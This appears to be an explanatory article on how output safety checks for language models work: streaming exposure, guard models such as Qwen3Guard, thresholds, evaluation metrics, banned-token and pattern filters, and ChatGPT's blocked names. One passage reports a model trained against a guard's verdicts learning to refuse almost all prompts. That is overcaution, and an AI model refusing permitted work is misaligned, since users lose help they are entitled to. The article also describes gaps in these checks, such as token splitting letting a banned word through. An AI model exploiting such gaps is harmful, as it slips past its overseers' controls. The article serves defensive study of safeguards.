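# Token-Level and Response-Level Safety Checks on Language Model Outputs

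## What is an output check, and what can it do with a response?

An output check is software, separate from the language model, that compares the model's text with a policy and determines whether the text is allowed. It can act on the text before it reaches the user or shortly after. Developers also call such checks guardrails, safety classifiers or moderation filters. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) describes them as a standard component of language model deployments.

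For an output check, a "harmful" response is one that breaks the operator's rules, and those rules differ between companies. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes a Meta model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe, which came with six categories of harm: violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances, self-harm, and criminal planning. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a different list. Its page for software developers, *Refusals and fallback*, covers cyber harm, biological harm, and help with building competing AI models, which the company's commercial terms restrict.

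### Tokens and streaming

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it uses the user's prompt and the prefix, which is the part of the response written so far, to compute a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the prefix and repeats this until it picks a marker that ends the response. A check that runs at token 40 of a 300-token response cannot read the other 260 tokens, because the model has not written them yet.

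A developer can wait for the whole answer before showing any of it, which is the default in OpenAI's API, the interface through which other companies' programs call its models. Long answers take time, so most chat products stream the response, showing it while the model is still writing. In OpenAI's sample output for developers, a joke arrives in pieces, starting with "Why", then "don't", then "scientists".

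When a response is streamed, a person may read a sentence before any check has evaluated it. OpenAI warns developers that partial text may be harder to evaluate. If a developer requests OpenAI's moderation scores along with a response, they arrive only when the full output is ready. An application that streams and relies on those scores will therefore have displayed the whole response before it can detect a problem. Kavumba and colleagues describe a choice between latency and an "exposure window". The product either holds the response back until the check has finished or shows text that the check may later flag. *NExT-Guard* (2026), a paper on checks for streamed text, puts the start of the exposure at the first unsafe token.

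### Refusals, prompt checks and output checks

A user who asks for something forbidden and gets no answer often cannot tell what stopped it. The model may have written a refusal, usually an apology and perhaps an explanation, because developers train language models to decline certain requests. A check on the prompt may have ended the exchange before the model wrote anything. Or an output check may have interrupted the model's answer or removed it.

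Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes what a developer's program receives in three cases. When Claude itself refuses, the program receives an ordinary text response. When input fails the API's validation, the program receives an error code. When a classifier intervenes during streaming, the program receives a technically successful response with "refusal" as its stop reason. A developer who monitors only errors will therefore miss the classifier's interventions.

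Kavumba and colleagues note that a single guardrail commonly checks both prompts and outputs. The classifiers on Anthropic's recent models, for example, can decline a request before any output or partway through the answer. Unlike a prompt, a streamed response is still incomplete when the check reads it. The prompt check may also read much more than the user typed. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, the checks on Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 cover stored memory, web search results and files, so a document can trigger a block even if nothing in the user's own message would.

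Knowing whether a prompt is safe is not enough to tell whether the response is. Inan and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to buy a tiger in America and an assistant that suggests stealing one from a zoo. The question is innocent, but the answer recommends a crime. When someone asks for something dangerous and the model declines, the prompt breaks the policy but the response is harmless.

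### Token, sentence or whole response

Checks differ in how much new text they wait for before giving a verdict. A response-level check gives one verdict when the response is complete, while a token-level check gives a verdict or a score at every token. Other checks fall in between and work on sentences or on chunks of some other size.

*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats all of these as one procedure run on different schedules. In a response of *T* tokens, a token-level check runs at every position from 1 to *T*, and a response-level check runs once, at *T*. The paper's sentence-level check runs wherever punctuation closes a sentence, and once more at the end if the last sentence is unfinished. A 300-token answer in 15 sentences would therefore get 300 verdicts from the token-level check, 15 from the sentence-level check and one from the response-level check.

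A token-level check at token 40 can use the prompt and all 40 tokens, but not the text that follows. *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a check that blocks a response at the word "overdose" when the passage is about preventing one. A response-level check could have used the rest of the passage, but it would have given its verdict only after the last word. Yu and colleagues argue that checking whole responses happens too late and that single tokens provide too little information, an argument that also supports the sentence-level product they are proposing. Measurements are needed to determine whether sentences are the best compromise.

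Response-level checks, which judge completed text, came first. Developers initially reused services that companies had built to moderate online content, such as Perspective API, OpenAI's moderation service and Microsoft's Azure Content Safety. Inan and colleagues objected in 2023 that none of these services distinguished what a user asks from what an AI system answers, that each enforced one fixed policy, that outsiders could not retrain them, and that their underlying models were small. Meta responded that December with Llama Guard, a 7-billion-parameter language model that takes the policy as part of its input, so developers can rewrite the rules without retraining it. Other guard models followed, including WildGuard and ShieldGemma in 2024, and OpenAI updated its moderation model in September of that year. Token-level checks became a separate line of work in 2025 and 2026, with systems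 such as ShieldHead, Kelp and the streaming version of Qwen3Guard, a family of guard models introduced in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). NExT-Guard, Kavumba and colleagues' StreamGuard, and FreoStream followed.

### From score to action

Most checks first estimate how likely it is that the text breaks the policy, then compare that estimate with a threshold to decide whether to act. In Yu and colleagues' notation, the check computes *p*(unsafe | *x*, prefix), where *x* is the user's query, and acts if the result is at least the threshold η. A prefix that scores 0.7 passes when η is 0.9 but triggers the check when η is 0.5, so the operator's choice of η can change the decision even when the text and classifier stay the same.

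Many checks score several categories at once. A common way to combine the scores is to take the highest, so a response scoring 0.1 for violence and 0.8 for self-harm scores 0.8 overall. Inan and colleagues did this to compare moderation services whose categories did not match. Operators can also set a separate threshold for each category. Customers of Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service can do this by severity level, with one setting for prompts and another for the model's answers (*Content filtering*).

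The labels on these settings can mislead. In Bedrock Guardrails, a product from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, the developer chooses a "filter strength", and high strength means a low threshold for blocking. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* gives an example in which a filter at HIGH strength blocks content even when the check has only LOW confidence that the content is violent. Some checks also have a middle verdict between safe and unsafe. Yu and colleagues call theirs "uncertain" and let the operator decide whether to step in or watch a little longer.

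Once a score crosses the threshold, the operator has several options.

The check **releases** the text to the user if the score stays below the threshold. A check that holds text back releases each chunk separately. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two streaming modes. In the default mode, the guardrail scans each chunk before sending it on. In the other mode, chunks go out immediately, and the guardrail can only block those that come after the one it flags.

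An output check can **stop** a response before it is finished. With Claude, the developer's program receives a category such as "cyber" and a short explanation, along with any text that had already arrived. Anthropic tells developers to treat that text as incomplete and discard it. Developers must also remove or rephrase the turn that caused the refusal, or clear the conversation, because continuing with the same history brings more refusals.

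An output check can **withdraw** text that the user has already seen. Fortune (2025) reported that when users of the Chinese company DeepSeek's app or website asked its R1 model about Tiananmen Square, the chatbot began typing an account of the 1989 massacre, then deleted it and displayed a stock message that began "Sorry, that's beyond my current scope." The deletion looks like the work of a check that runs separately from the model, since the model had begun writing the account, though Fortune describes only what appeared on the screen. Users could still read the text or take a screenshot before it was deleted.

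An output check can replace the whole response with a prepared message, or replace only the offending part. For example, Bedrock Guardrails can swap a person's name or email address for a tag such as {NAME} or {EMAIL} and let the rest through. AWS offers this masking only for sensitive information, and not in the mode that releases chunks of the response before scanning them.

An output check can **hand the flagged request to another model**, a less capable one, which is known as fallback. Fallback is the default for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 in Anthropic's own apps, but developers who use the API have to switch it on themselves. Anthropic says that flagged biology and chemistry requests currently go to Claude Opus 5 and flagged offensive cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8, and that the user gets a notice and the answer is labeled. If the check interrupts a streamed answer, the second model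 continues from the text already written, which stays on the screen. If the application was not streaming, the API drops the partial text and the second model starts over.

A check can **log** its verdict and do nothing else. AWS calls this detect mode and recommends it for trying out a configuration before it affects customers. Logging can also lead to action later or elsewhere. OpenAI suggests that developers use moderation results to send a request for review or to intervene with accounts that submit flagged content. When a developer requests scores along with a response, OpenAI's model generates as usual, and OpenAI leaves it to the developer to set a threshold, check the scores before showing anything, and decide what action to take.

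### How to measure a check

A check can mistakenly let a harmful response through or flag a harmless one. Suppose a model writes 1,000 responses, of which 50 are harmful. The check flags 45 of the harmful responses and 19 of the 950 harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Harmless responses | 19 | 931 | 950 |
| All responses | 64 | 936 | 1,000 |

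*Recall* is the share of harmful responses that the check flags, here 45 of 50, or 90%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless responses that it flags, here 19 of 950, or 2%. *Precision* is the share of flagged responses that are actually harmful, here 45 of 64, or about 70%. So even with a false-positive rate of only 2%, about three in ten of the check's flags are wrong, and precision falls further as harmful responses become rarer. The *flag rate* is the share of all responses that the check flags, here 64 of 1,000, or 6.4%.

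Accuracy is of little use here because a check that never flagged anything would classify 950 of every 1,000 responses correctly, compared with 976 for this check.

Researchers often report a single figure, *F1*, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For the check in the table, F1 is about 0.79, which papers often multiply by 100 and write as 79. F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high, but it does not show which is lower. A second check that flags 38 of the 50 harmful responses and 8 of the harmless ones also has an F1 of about 0.79. It misses 12 harmful responses, compared with 5 for the first check, but interrupts 8 innocent users instead of 19. An operator worried about weapons and one running a homework helper would probably choose different checks. Raising the threshold of a single check also reduces false alarms but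 lets more harmful responses through.

The timing of a flag matters when a response is streamed. Recall counts a harmful response as caught even if the check flags it at the last word, when the user may have already read the rest. Yu and colleagues therefore also report the share of harmful responses that a check catches within the first one, two, four or six sentences. For harmless responses, they use a *streaming false-positive rate*, which counts a response as a false alarm if the check flags it at any point while the model is writing. This is stricter than judging only the full response, because a stream stopped at the third sentence never reaches the fourth, which might have made the meaning clear.

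A check's score also depends on what the test set contains. Kavumba and colleagues report an F1 of 97.5 for the largest version of StreamGuard on one streaming test. All 813 responses in that test are unsafe, so false alarms are impossible, precision is always 100%, and the F1 depends only on recall, which was 95.1%. A check that flagged every response would score 100. On a different test, XSTest-Resp, the same model wrongly flagged 4.5% of the harmless responses, which share much of their vocabulary with unsafe requests.

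## How does a check judge a whole response?

Most recent response-level checks are guard models, which read the whole exchange and write a short verdict on it. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (October 2025) describes one such model, Qwen3Guard-Gen, made by the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba. The model is a useful example because the team published the instructions it reads, how they labeled its training data, and its scores on many public tests. It comes in three sizes, with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and has a token-level counterpart, Qwen3Guard-Stream.

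### What the guard reads and writes

To get a verdict on a response, the operator's program fills in a template and sends it to Qwen3Guard-Gen as one long prompt. The template starts with the task, which is to decide whether the assistant's last response is safe, name the category of any unsafe content, and say whether the response is a refusal. It then gives one-sentence definitions of three severity levels ("safe", "controversial" and "unsafe"), a list of categories and a definition of refusal. Next, it includes the dialogue, because a response like "yes, that would work" can't be judged without the question. The template ends with the format for the reply.

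The categories for responses are violence, non-violent illegal acts, sexual content, personal information, suicide and self-harm, unethical acts, politically sensitive topics, and copyright violation. A ninth category, for prompts only, covers attempts to override the model's instructions. The template gives only the category names, while the team's full policy defines them, sometimes in ways the names don't suggest. For example, "politically sensitive topics" means deliberately false information about governments, historical events or public figures. The guard has to learn these definitions from its training examples.

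Qwen3Guard-Gen outputs three lines, for severity, category and refusal. In an example from Qwen's launch post, a user asks how to make a bomb and the assistant says it can't help. The guard labels the response safe, with no category, and marks it as a refusal. When given only the question, the guard labels it unsafe, in the violent category.

The refusal line is useful when developers use the guard's verdicts to train other models. The Qwen team tried rewarding a small model, Qwen3-4B, whenever the guard rated its output safe. The model learned to refuse almost everything. With its step-by-step reasoning switched off, its refusal rate on a test of mostly harmful prompts rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. When the team also rewarded helpfulness and penalized refusals, the rate was 5.3%, and a separate guard model, WildGuard, still rated 98.1% of the responses safe.

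A written verdict seems to leave no score to compare with a threshold, but an operator can recover one. Before a guard writes "safe" or "unsafe", it computes a number called a logit for every token it could write next. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FlexGuard*, converted the logits for those two words into a probability. If *u* is the logit for "unsafe" and *s* the logit for "safe", then

*p*(unsafe) = exp(*u*) / (exp(*u*) + exp(*s*))

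With *u* = 2 and *s* = 0, the probability is about 0.88. The guard would most likely write "unsafe", but an operator with a threshold of 0.9 would let the response through.

### Where the training labels came from

Qwen3Guard-Gen was trained on more than 1.19 million samples, of which 59% were responses and the rest prompts. Some samples came from people and some from language models. Its developers generated prompts from lists of keywords for each category. They also paired unsafe prompts with similarly worded harmless ones, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", so that the guard would not flag prompts just for containing the word "make". Harmful responses were harder to collect because chat models are trained to refuse, so the developers got them from base models, which lack that safety training.

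Several Qwen models then labeled the unlabeled samples, and the team combined their answers by voting, with a small set of human-labeled samples as a reference. For the category and refusal labels, the team used the most common answer. On a human-labeled validation set, the combined severity labels reached an F1 above 0.9. That is good agreement, but some errors remain, and because the models are all from one family, they may share mistakes that voting can't remove.

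### The "controversial" label

The policy defines "controversial" content as content whose harmfulness depends on the context or the application. Few samples carried that label, so the team had to find more. In early experiments, the team had noticed that the mix of training data affects how tolerant a guard becomes. When the team doubled the proportion of safe examples, starting from an even mix, the model began to pass some borderline samples it had previously classified as unsafe.

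The team used this effect to find borderline samples. It split the training data into halves A and B. On half A it trained two kinds of model, one with extra safe samples and one with extra unsafe samples, to make one stricter than the other. Both kinds then labeled half B. The team gave each sample the label they agreed on, or "controversial" if they disagreed, then swapped the halves and repeated the procedure. It split the data because models tend to repeat what they memorized when they label their own training samples.

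The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* contradicts itself on which training mix produces the strict model and which produces the loose one. In its early experiment, extra safe samples made a model looser, but in its description of the procedure, the strict model gets the extra safe samples. This contradiction doesn't affect the final labels, because any disagreement between the two models counts. The procedure finds samples whose label changes with the training mix, which is only a stand-in for the disagreement that the policy describes, since nobody asks people or companies with different rules what they would allow.

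In a second round of cleaning, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, helped correct the labels. This raised the 4-billion-parameter guard's average F1 by 0.5 to 1.1 points, depending on the task and mode.

Without retraining the guard, an operator can run it in strict mode, which counts controversial content as unsafe, or loose mode, which counts it as safe. On ToxicChat, a set of real users' queries to a chatbot, a 4-billion-parameter version trained without the controversial label scored 71.1, while the version with the label scored 80.9 in loose mode and 66.2 in strict mode. On six public sets of responses, the better mode beat the version without the label by about two points at most, and it scored slightly lower on two of the sets.

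*OpenGuardrails* (2025), which describes a competing system, criticizes the switch for treating all controversial content the same way. An operator can't, for example, be strict about self-harm and loose about insults.

### How well Qwen3Guard-Gen scores

The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Gen averages an F1 of 83.9 on seven English test sets of responses. WildGuard-7B, the best of the older guards compared, averages 79.9, and Meta's Llama Guard 4, with 12 billion parameters, averages 67.5. Training seems to matter more than size, since the smallest Qwen3Guard-Gen, with 0.6 billion parameters, averages 82.0.

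The Qwen averages overstate the performance an operator can expect, because the team picked whichever mode scored better on each test set, while an operator has to choose a mode before knowing the answers. Using the published scores for a single mode throughout, the 8-billion-parameter model averages 83.6 on responses in strict mode and 82.4 in loose mode, so it still leads. One of the seven test sets is Qwen's own, built from the output of reasoning models. Without it, strict mode's lead over WildGuard shrinks from 3.7 points to 2.2.

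The choice of mode matters much more on prompts. The published average is 90.0, but it drops to 86.2 in strict mode and 86.3 in loose mode. Both are below the 87.0 that PolyGuard-Qwen-7B, an older guard, scores.

Ding and colleagues at the Hong Kong Polytechnic University and ByteDance tested some of the same guards on six public sets of responses and found a smaller gap. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B averaged 87.4 in strict mode and 87.6 in loose mode, and WildGuard averaged 86.1. Much of the difference between the two studies comes from the SafeRLHF test set. WildGuard scored 64.2 on it in Qwen's tests and 92.7 in Ding and colleagues' tests, and Llama Guard 3 scored 45.2 and 89.5 respectively. Differences that large suggest that the teams used different parts of the data or different labels.

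### Why the test sets disagree

Each test set comes with labels that reflect someone's policy. A guard that follows a different policy loses points even where its verdicts are reasonable. These are F1 scores from the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* on two sets of English prompts, Aegis and OpenAI Moderation:

| Guard | Aegis | OpenAI Moderation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, strict | 91.4 | 68.8 |
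| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, loose | 76.0 | 81.3 |
| WildGuard-7B | 89.4 | 72.1 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 70.3 | 82.1 |

The first two rows show the same model with the same weights. When the operator switches it from strict to loose, its score rises 12.5 points on OpenAI Moderation and falls 15.4 on Aegis. WildGuard scores 19 points higher than ShieldGemma on Aegis but 10 points lower on OpenAI Moderation, so a buyer who looked at only one column could pick the wrong guard.

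The Qwen team found that test sets differ more in how they label prompts than in how they label responses. The team suggested that this is because some test sets count borderline prompts as safe, since the model is expected to answer them safely, while others count risky prompts as unsafe even if the answer would have been harmless. A finished response leaves less to guess. The largest gap between strict and loose mode on any of the seven response sets was 6.3 points, on SafeRLHF.

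One experiment supports the idea that guards learn the policy of their training data. In *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) trained the same guard design, LR-Guard, separately on three sets of prompts. Each version did best on the test that matched its training data. On ToxicChat, the version trained on ToxicChat scored 83.7, and the other two scored 70.4 and 69.3. Some of that gap probably comes from how real users write, not only from policy.

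### Why one F1 score cannot rank guards

Even with an agreed policy, F1 depends on how many of the test items are unsafe. If a share π of the items is unsafe, a check that flags everything has a recall of 1 and a precision of π, so its score is

F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) applied this formula to R-Judge, a test of whether models can spot unsafe behavior in records of AI agents at work. Because 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" scores 0.69. Five models scored lower than that, even though they could tell some of the safe records from the unsafe ones.

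The same arithmetic changes how to read an experiment by Ding and colleagues, who tested how well guards perform when the policy gets stricter or looser but the texts stay the same. They built a test called FlexBench, in which annotators graded 2,000 responses as benign, low, moderate, high or extreme in severity. Half are benign, and the rest are divided evenly among the other four grades. Under the strict policy, only benign responses are safe. The moderate policy also allows low severity, and the loose policy allows moderate severity as well. For guards that answer "safe" or "unsafe", the team used held-out data to choose a separate threshold for each policy.

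| Response F1 on FlexBench | Strict | Moderate | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 69.2 | 81.2 | 79.5 |
| WildGuard-7B | 66.7 | 54.5 | 74.6 |
| Llama Guard 3-8B | 66.7 | 70.5 | 69.7 |
| Flagging everything (calculated from the formula) | 66.7 | 54.5 | 40.0 |

Ding and colleagues concluded that guards built for one policy are brittle under another. But under the strict and moderate policies, WildGuard's scores match, to two decimal places, those of a check that flags every response. Tuning most likely pushed its threshold so low that it flagged everything. An F1 of 66.7 may therefore mean that the guard had stopped distinguishing between responses, rather than that it was mediocre at it. Scores are also hard to compare across policies, because half of the responses are unsafe under the strict policy and only a quarter are under the loose one.

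*TRACE* (2026) compared 18 guards on missed harm and false alarms and found very different trade-offs, which F1 alone would hide. An operator can use published rankings to narrow the list of candidates, but to choose a guard it needs both error rates, measured on traffic like its own and labeled under its own rules.

Ding and colleagues designed their own model, FlexGuard, to make the policy adjustable. It gives each response a severity score from 0 to 100, and the operator picks the cutoff, such as 20 for a strict policy or 60 for a loose one. It averaged 80.3 on the FlexBench responses with tuned cutoffs, compared with 76.6 for Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B. FlexGuard had an advantage there because its training used the same severity scale as the test. On the six public response sets, it led Qwen3Guard-Gen by less than one point.

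### Guards that write out their reasons

Qwen3Guard-Gen gives its verdict directly, in about 12 tokens. GuardReasoner, a guard model from 2025, first writes an explanation of up to several hundred words and then gives its labels. The explanation is meant to help it judge responses whose harm is indirect. In *REALGUARD*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the speed of the two kinds of guard by running them on the same test sets, eight inputs at a time, and recording the average time per input.

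| Guard | How it reaches a verdict | Response F1 | Time for the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4-12B | Directly | 64.4 | 62 ms |
| WildGuard-7B | Directly | 77.9 | 74 ms |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, strict | Directly | 81.3 | 64 ms |
| GuardReasoner-8B | Written reasons first | 81.0 | 792 ms |
| ThinkGuard-8B | Verdict first, reasons optional | 79.5 | 38 ms |
| YuFeng-XGuard-Reason-8B | Verdict first, reasons optional | 79.1 | 34 ms |
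| CoLaGuard-8B | Reasoning in hidden states | 81.7 | 59 ms |
| REALGUARD-8B | Reasoning in hidden states | 81.6 | 57 ms |

GuardReasoner took about 12 times as long as Qwen3Guard-Gen and was no better at judging responses. If a product holds the answer back until the check finishes, users would wait about 0.8 seconds longer with GuardReasoner at these speeds, and less than 0.1 seconds longer with Qwen3Guard-Gen.

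These guards differ in their training data as well as their method, so the table alone can't show whether reasoning helps. For a closer comparison, Liu and colleagues trained two copies of each GuardReasoner model, one to give labels directly and the other to keep writing reasons. With 8 billion parameters, the copy that wrote reasons scored 80.8 on responses, compared with 79.9 for the direct copy. With 3 billion and 1 billion parameters, the direct copies scored higher, by 0.7 and 0.9 points. All the copies came from models that had already learned to reason, so the direct ones may have kept some of the benefit. Still, the results give little support for having a guard write out reasons for every response.

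ThinkGuard and YuFeng-XGuard also learned from written reasons, but they give the verdict first and explain it only if someone asks. That makes the verdict fast, but an explanation adds more than a second. An explanation written afterwards can't improve the verdict, though it may help a person reviewing a blocked response.

### Guards that reason in hidden states

A guard can also save time by doing its intermediate work without writing any words. At each token, a language model computes a hidden state, a long vector of numbers that it normally uses to choose the next token. A guard such as REALGUARD instead feeds the vector back into itself as the next input, and repeats this a few times before writing its labels.

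Liu and colleagues started from GuardReasoner and replaced its written reasoning with steps in hidden states. They did this in three stages, first removing the reasoning about whether the request was harmful, then about whether the response was a refusal, and last about whether the response was harmful. After each step, the finished guard computes the probability that its reasoning is complete, and it stops once this probability passes a threshold or it reaches a fixed limit. The 8-billion-parameter version used 1.6 steps on average, compared with 269 written tokens for GuardReasoner, and reached its verdict 14 times as fast.

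On responses, REALGUARD scored 0.6 points higher than GuardReasoner and 0.3 points higher than Qwen3Guard-Gen in strict mode. The 0.3-point margin is about the size of the variation between REALGUARD's training runs, so it is not a clear improvement. The main benefit of reasoning in hidden states is that it makes a reasoning guard about as fast as one that judges without reasoning first.

The drawback is that nobody can read the guard's reasoning. Liu and colleagues trained a second, smaller model to write an explanation from the dialogue and the guard's hidden states. Each explanation takes about a quarter of a second to write. A language model acting as judge accepted 87.7% of these explanations, but it still accepted 83.8% when the explainer saw only the dialogue. A plausible explanation is therefore weak evidence of how the guard decided, and Liu and colleagues warn that a fluent explanation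 can support a wrong verdict.

LR-Guard, which Islam and colleagues trained on three sets of prompts, goes further and avoids the repeated steps. It adds 32 special tokens after the prompt and processes them all in a single pass: eight for the most innocent reading, eight for the most harmful reading and 16 for weighing the two. Islam and colleagues report that, when handling one prompt at a time, it ran 19.4 times as fast as the guard it learned from, which writes out all three stages. Its F1 was within about 1.5 points of that guard's on each of the three sets when both had trained on matching data. They tested it only on prompts, so it is not yet clear how well the method works on responses.

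### Guards that read a policy at run time

A faster guard still depends on the policy used to label its training data. *SafePyramid* (2026), which tests how well guards follow rules given in the prompt, lists Llama Guard, WildGuard and Qwen3Guard among the guards that typically learn one fixed set of categories. Operators can rewrite the policy in Llama Guard's prompt, but the model may not follow a rule unlike those it was trained on.

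Newer guards let operators set their own rules, either by training the model to follow them or by adding settings around it. The template in *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) has a slot where an operator can redefine the built-in categories in ordinary language. *OpenGuardrails* lets each request include its own policy settings and threshold, so one installation could serve a children's homework app and a medical service under different rules.

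OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, reads an operator's written policy, reasons in words about the text it is checking, and then labels the text. To test it, OpenAI gave the guard several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference label under every policy. This standard is hard to meet because a guard that is right 90% of the time on each of five policies would get all five right only 59% of the time, if its errors were independent.

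OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the larger model was right 46.3% of the time by this measure. The general-purpose model it came from, gpt-oss-120b, was right 32.5% of the time, so training on policies helped considerably. GPT-5 with reasoning scored 43.2%, and Safety Reasoner, an internal OpenAI guard, scored 52.2%.

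The advantage is less obvious on public tests. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard scored 82.9 on OpenAI Moderation and 79.3 on ToxicChat. In the Qwen team's tests, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B scored 81.3 and 82.8 in loose mode. The comparison is rough because the teams ran their tests separately, and OpenAI had the benefit of using its own policies on a test set it had created. But the models differ greatly in size. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* page lists 117 billion parameters, although only 5.1 billion are active per token.

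OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labeled examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and recommends considering one for more complex risks. A policy-reading guard therefore makes the most sense when the rules change often or when labeled examples don't exist yet. OpenAI also warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's written reasoning may contain invented content, including rules that are not in the operator's policy.

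The guard is also slow and needs a lot of computing power. To limit this in its own products, OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to select which content to send to Safety Reasoner. In some cases, it runs Safety Reasoner in the background so the user doesn't have to wait, and intervenes later if Safety Reasoner flags the content as unsafe.

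## How does a check judge each token?

Guard models that write out a verdict are too slow to run at every token. In Liu and colleagues' tests, Qwen3Guard-Gen took 64 milliseconds per verdict. *ShieldHead* (Xuan, Mao and colleagues, 2025) reports that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model takes about 48 milliseconds to write one token. The two teams probably used different hardware, but waiting for a verdict after every token would roughly double the time a response takes. Token-level checks therefore use faster methods. Some apply fixed rules about which strings may appear, and others run a small classifier on numbers that a language model has already computed.

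### Banned tokens

The simplest rule prevents the model from choosing a particular token. Before each choice, a program can mask the banned token by setting its logit to minus infinity, which makes its probability zero. The other probabilities increase proportionally so that they still add up to one.

Masking a banned token changes the model's answer but doesn't stop the model from answering. Suppose a model is completing "The capital of France is" and gives " Paris" a probability of 90%, " Lyon" 6% and " Marseille" 4%. If the operator has banned " Paris", the model picks " Lyon" 60% of the time and " Marseille" 40%. The user sees a fluent but false sentence, with no sign that a rule caused the error.

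A ban on a token can also block more or less than the word it targets. The token that spells a forbidden word may also begin longer, harmless words, so the ban can block those too. The forbidden word can still get through, because the vocabulary usually contains other tokens that add up to the same spelling. Only someone who controls how the model picks its tokens can apply a mask.

### Banned words and patterns

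An operator can instead leave the model's choices alone and compare its text with a list of forbidden strings. Suppose a company doesn't want its chatbot to mention "Silver Kestrel", an unreleased product, and the model writes that name as three tokens: " Silver", " K" and "estrel". No single token matches the list. If the program displays each token immediately, the user will have read "Silver K" by the time the match is complete. The program therefore has to hold text back whenever the latest characters could be the start of a forbidden string. This is what happens if the model writes "Our Silver Kettle" instead:

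| New token | Newly displayed | Held back |
|---|---|---|
| "Our" | "Our" | nothing |
| " Silver" | nothing | " Silver" |
| " K" | nothing | " Silver K" |
| "ettle" | " Silver Kettle" | nothing |

If the last token had been "estrel", the program would have stopped the response before showing any of the name. The program never holds more text than the longest string on the list, so a list of short names causes only brief delays. Masking would avoid these delays, since the program could ban "estrel" whenever the text ends in "Silver K", but the user would then see "Silver K" followed by whatever the model wrote instead.

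Operators use patterns to find personal data and secrets, because no list could contain every email address or card number. A pattern describes the shape of a string, such as 16 digits in a row or some characters on either side of an @ sign. Patterns can delay ordinary text more often than names do, because any number might be the start of a card number, and the program has to hold it until the next character shows where it ends. Most card numbers include a check digit calculated from the other digits. By verifying this digit, a program can rule out about nine in ten random 16-digit numbers, but it has no similar test for names and street addresses.

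Matching parts of words flags harmless text. A filter for "kill" would interrupt a chatbot helping someone write a résumé, because the same letters appear in "skill". The operator can require a space or punctuation mark on each side of the match, but then the program has to wait for one more token, which might turn "kill" into "killdeer", a bird. Matching the whole word still checks only its spelling, so the filter flags a threat, a crime novel and instructions for killing a frozen computer process alike.

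### The names that stopped ChatGPT

In late 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer". 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer': ChatGPT Breaks When Asked About Two Law Professors* reported the same problem with the names Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley. If a user mentioned either name, even in the middle of a conversation, the app displayed "I'm unable to produce a response" and ended the chat. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) listed six such names in *3rd December 2024*, adding Brian Hood, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

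The evidence points to a fixed rule applied to the model's output. According to Willison, the names caused no trouble in OpenAI's API, so the rule was probably in the ChatGPT app, not the model. In the forum thread *Why does ChatGPT throw an error when outputting "David Mayer"?*, one commenter described asking about the aliases of Akhmed Chatayev, whom others had linked to the name David Mayer. By the commenter's account, the question did not include the forbidden name, but ChatGPT started to answer and then showed an error. The commenter also noted that most models split "David Mayer" into at least two tokens, so a ban on a single token would not explain the error. A news report in the AI Incident Database described the cause as a hard-coded filter that stops the output before it reaches the user.

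Willison wrote that many of the six people had complained that ChatGPT defamed them. In 2023, the chatbot made false claims about Hood, an Australian mayor. Blocking a name prevents new false claims about that person, but it also blocks all true ones. Zittrain, a Harvard professor who directs the Berkman Klein Center, compared the result to Windows' "blue screen of death" (Berkman Klein Center, 2024). The rule also could not distinguish between people with the same name, and 404 Media could not tell which David Mayer it was meant for.

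OpenAI said its internal privacy tools had flagged "David Mayer" but gave no details of how they worked, according to a press report quoted by Mind Matters. The company removed that block within days, but several of the other names still caused errors, according to The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things*.

### A second model that scores every token

A check that takes meaning into account needs a model that has learned from examples. Qwen3Guard-Stream, the token-level version of Qwen3Guard, is a language model that runs separately from the chatbot. The operator's program sends it the user's prompt and then each token of the response as the chatbot writes it. At each token, the guard computes a hidden state, as any language model does, but feeds it into small classifiers, called heads, that output safety labels instead of text.

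The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes two sets of heads, one for the prompt and one for the response. If **h** is the hidden state from the guard's last layer, the response heads compute

**x** = LayerNorm(*W*<sub>pre</sub> **h**)

severity = Softmax(*W*<sub>risk</sub> **x**)

category = Softmax(*W*<sub>cat</sub> **x**)

Each *W* is a grid of numbers that the guard learned in training. The first multiplies the hidden state, and LayerNorm rescales the result to a standard range. The second produces one number for each severity level, and Softmax turns these into probabilities that add up to one. For example, if the numbers for "safe", "controversial" and "unsafe" are 0.2, 1 and 2, the probabilities are about 11%, 24% and 65%. The third grid does the same for the categories of harm. The prompt heads work the same way, with their own weights, but classify the prompt only once, at its end.

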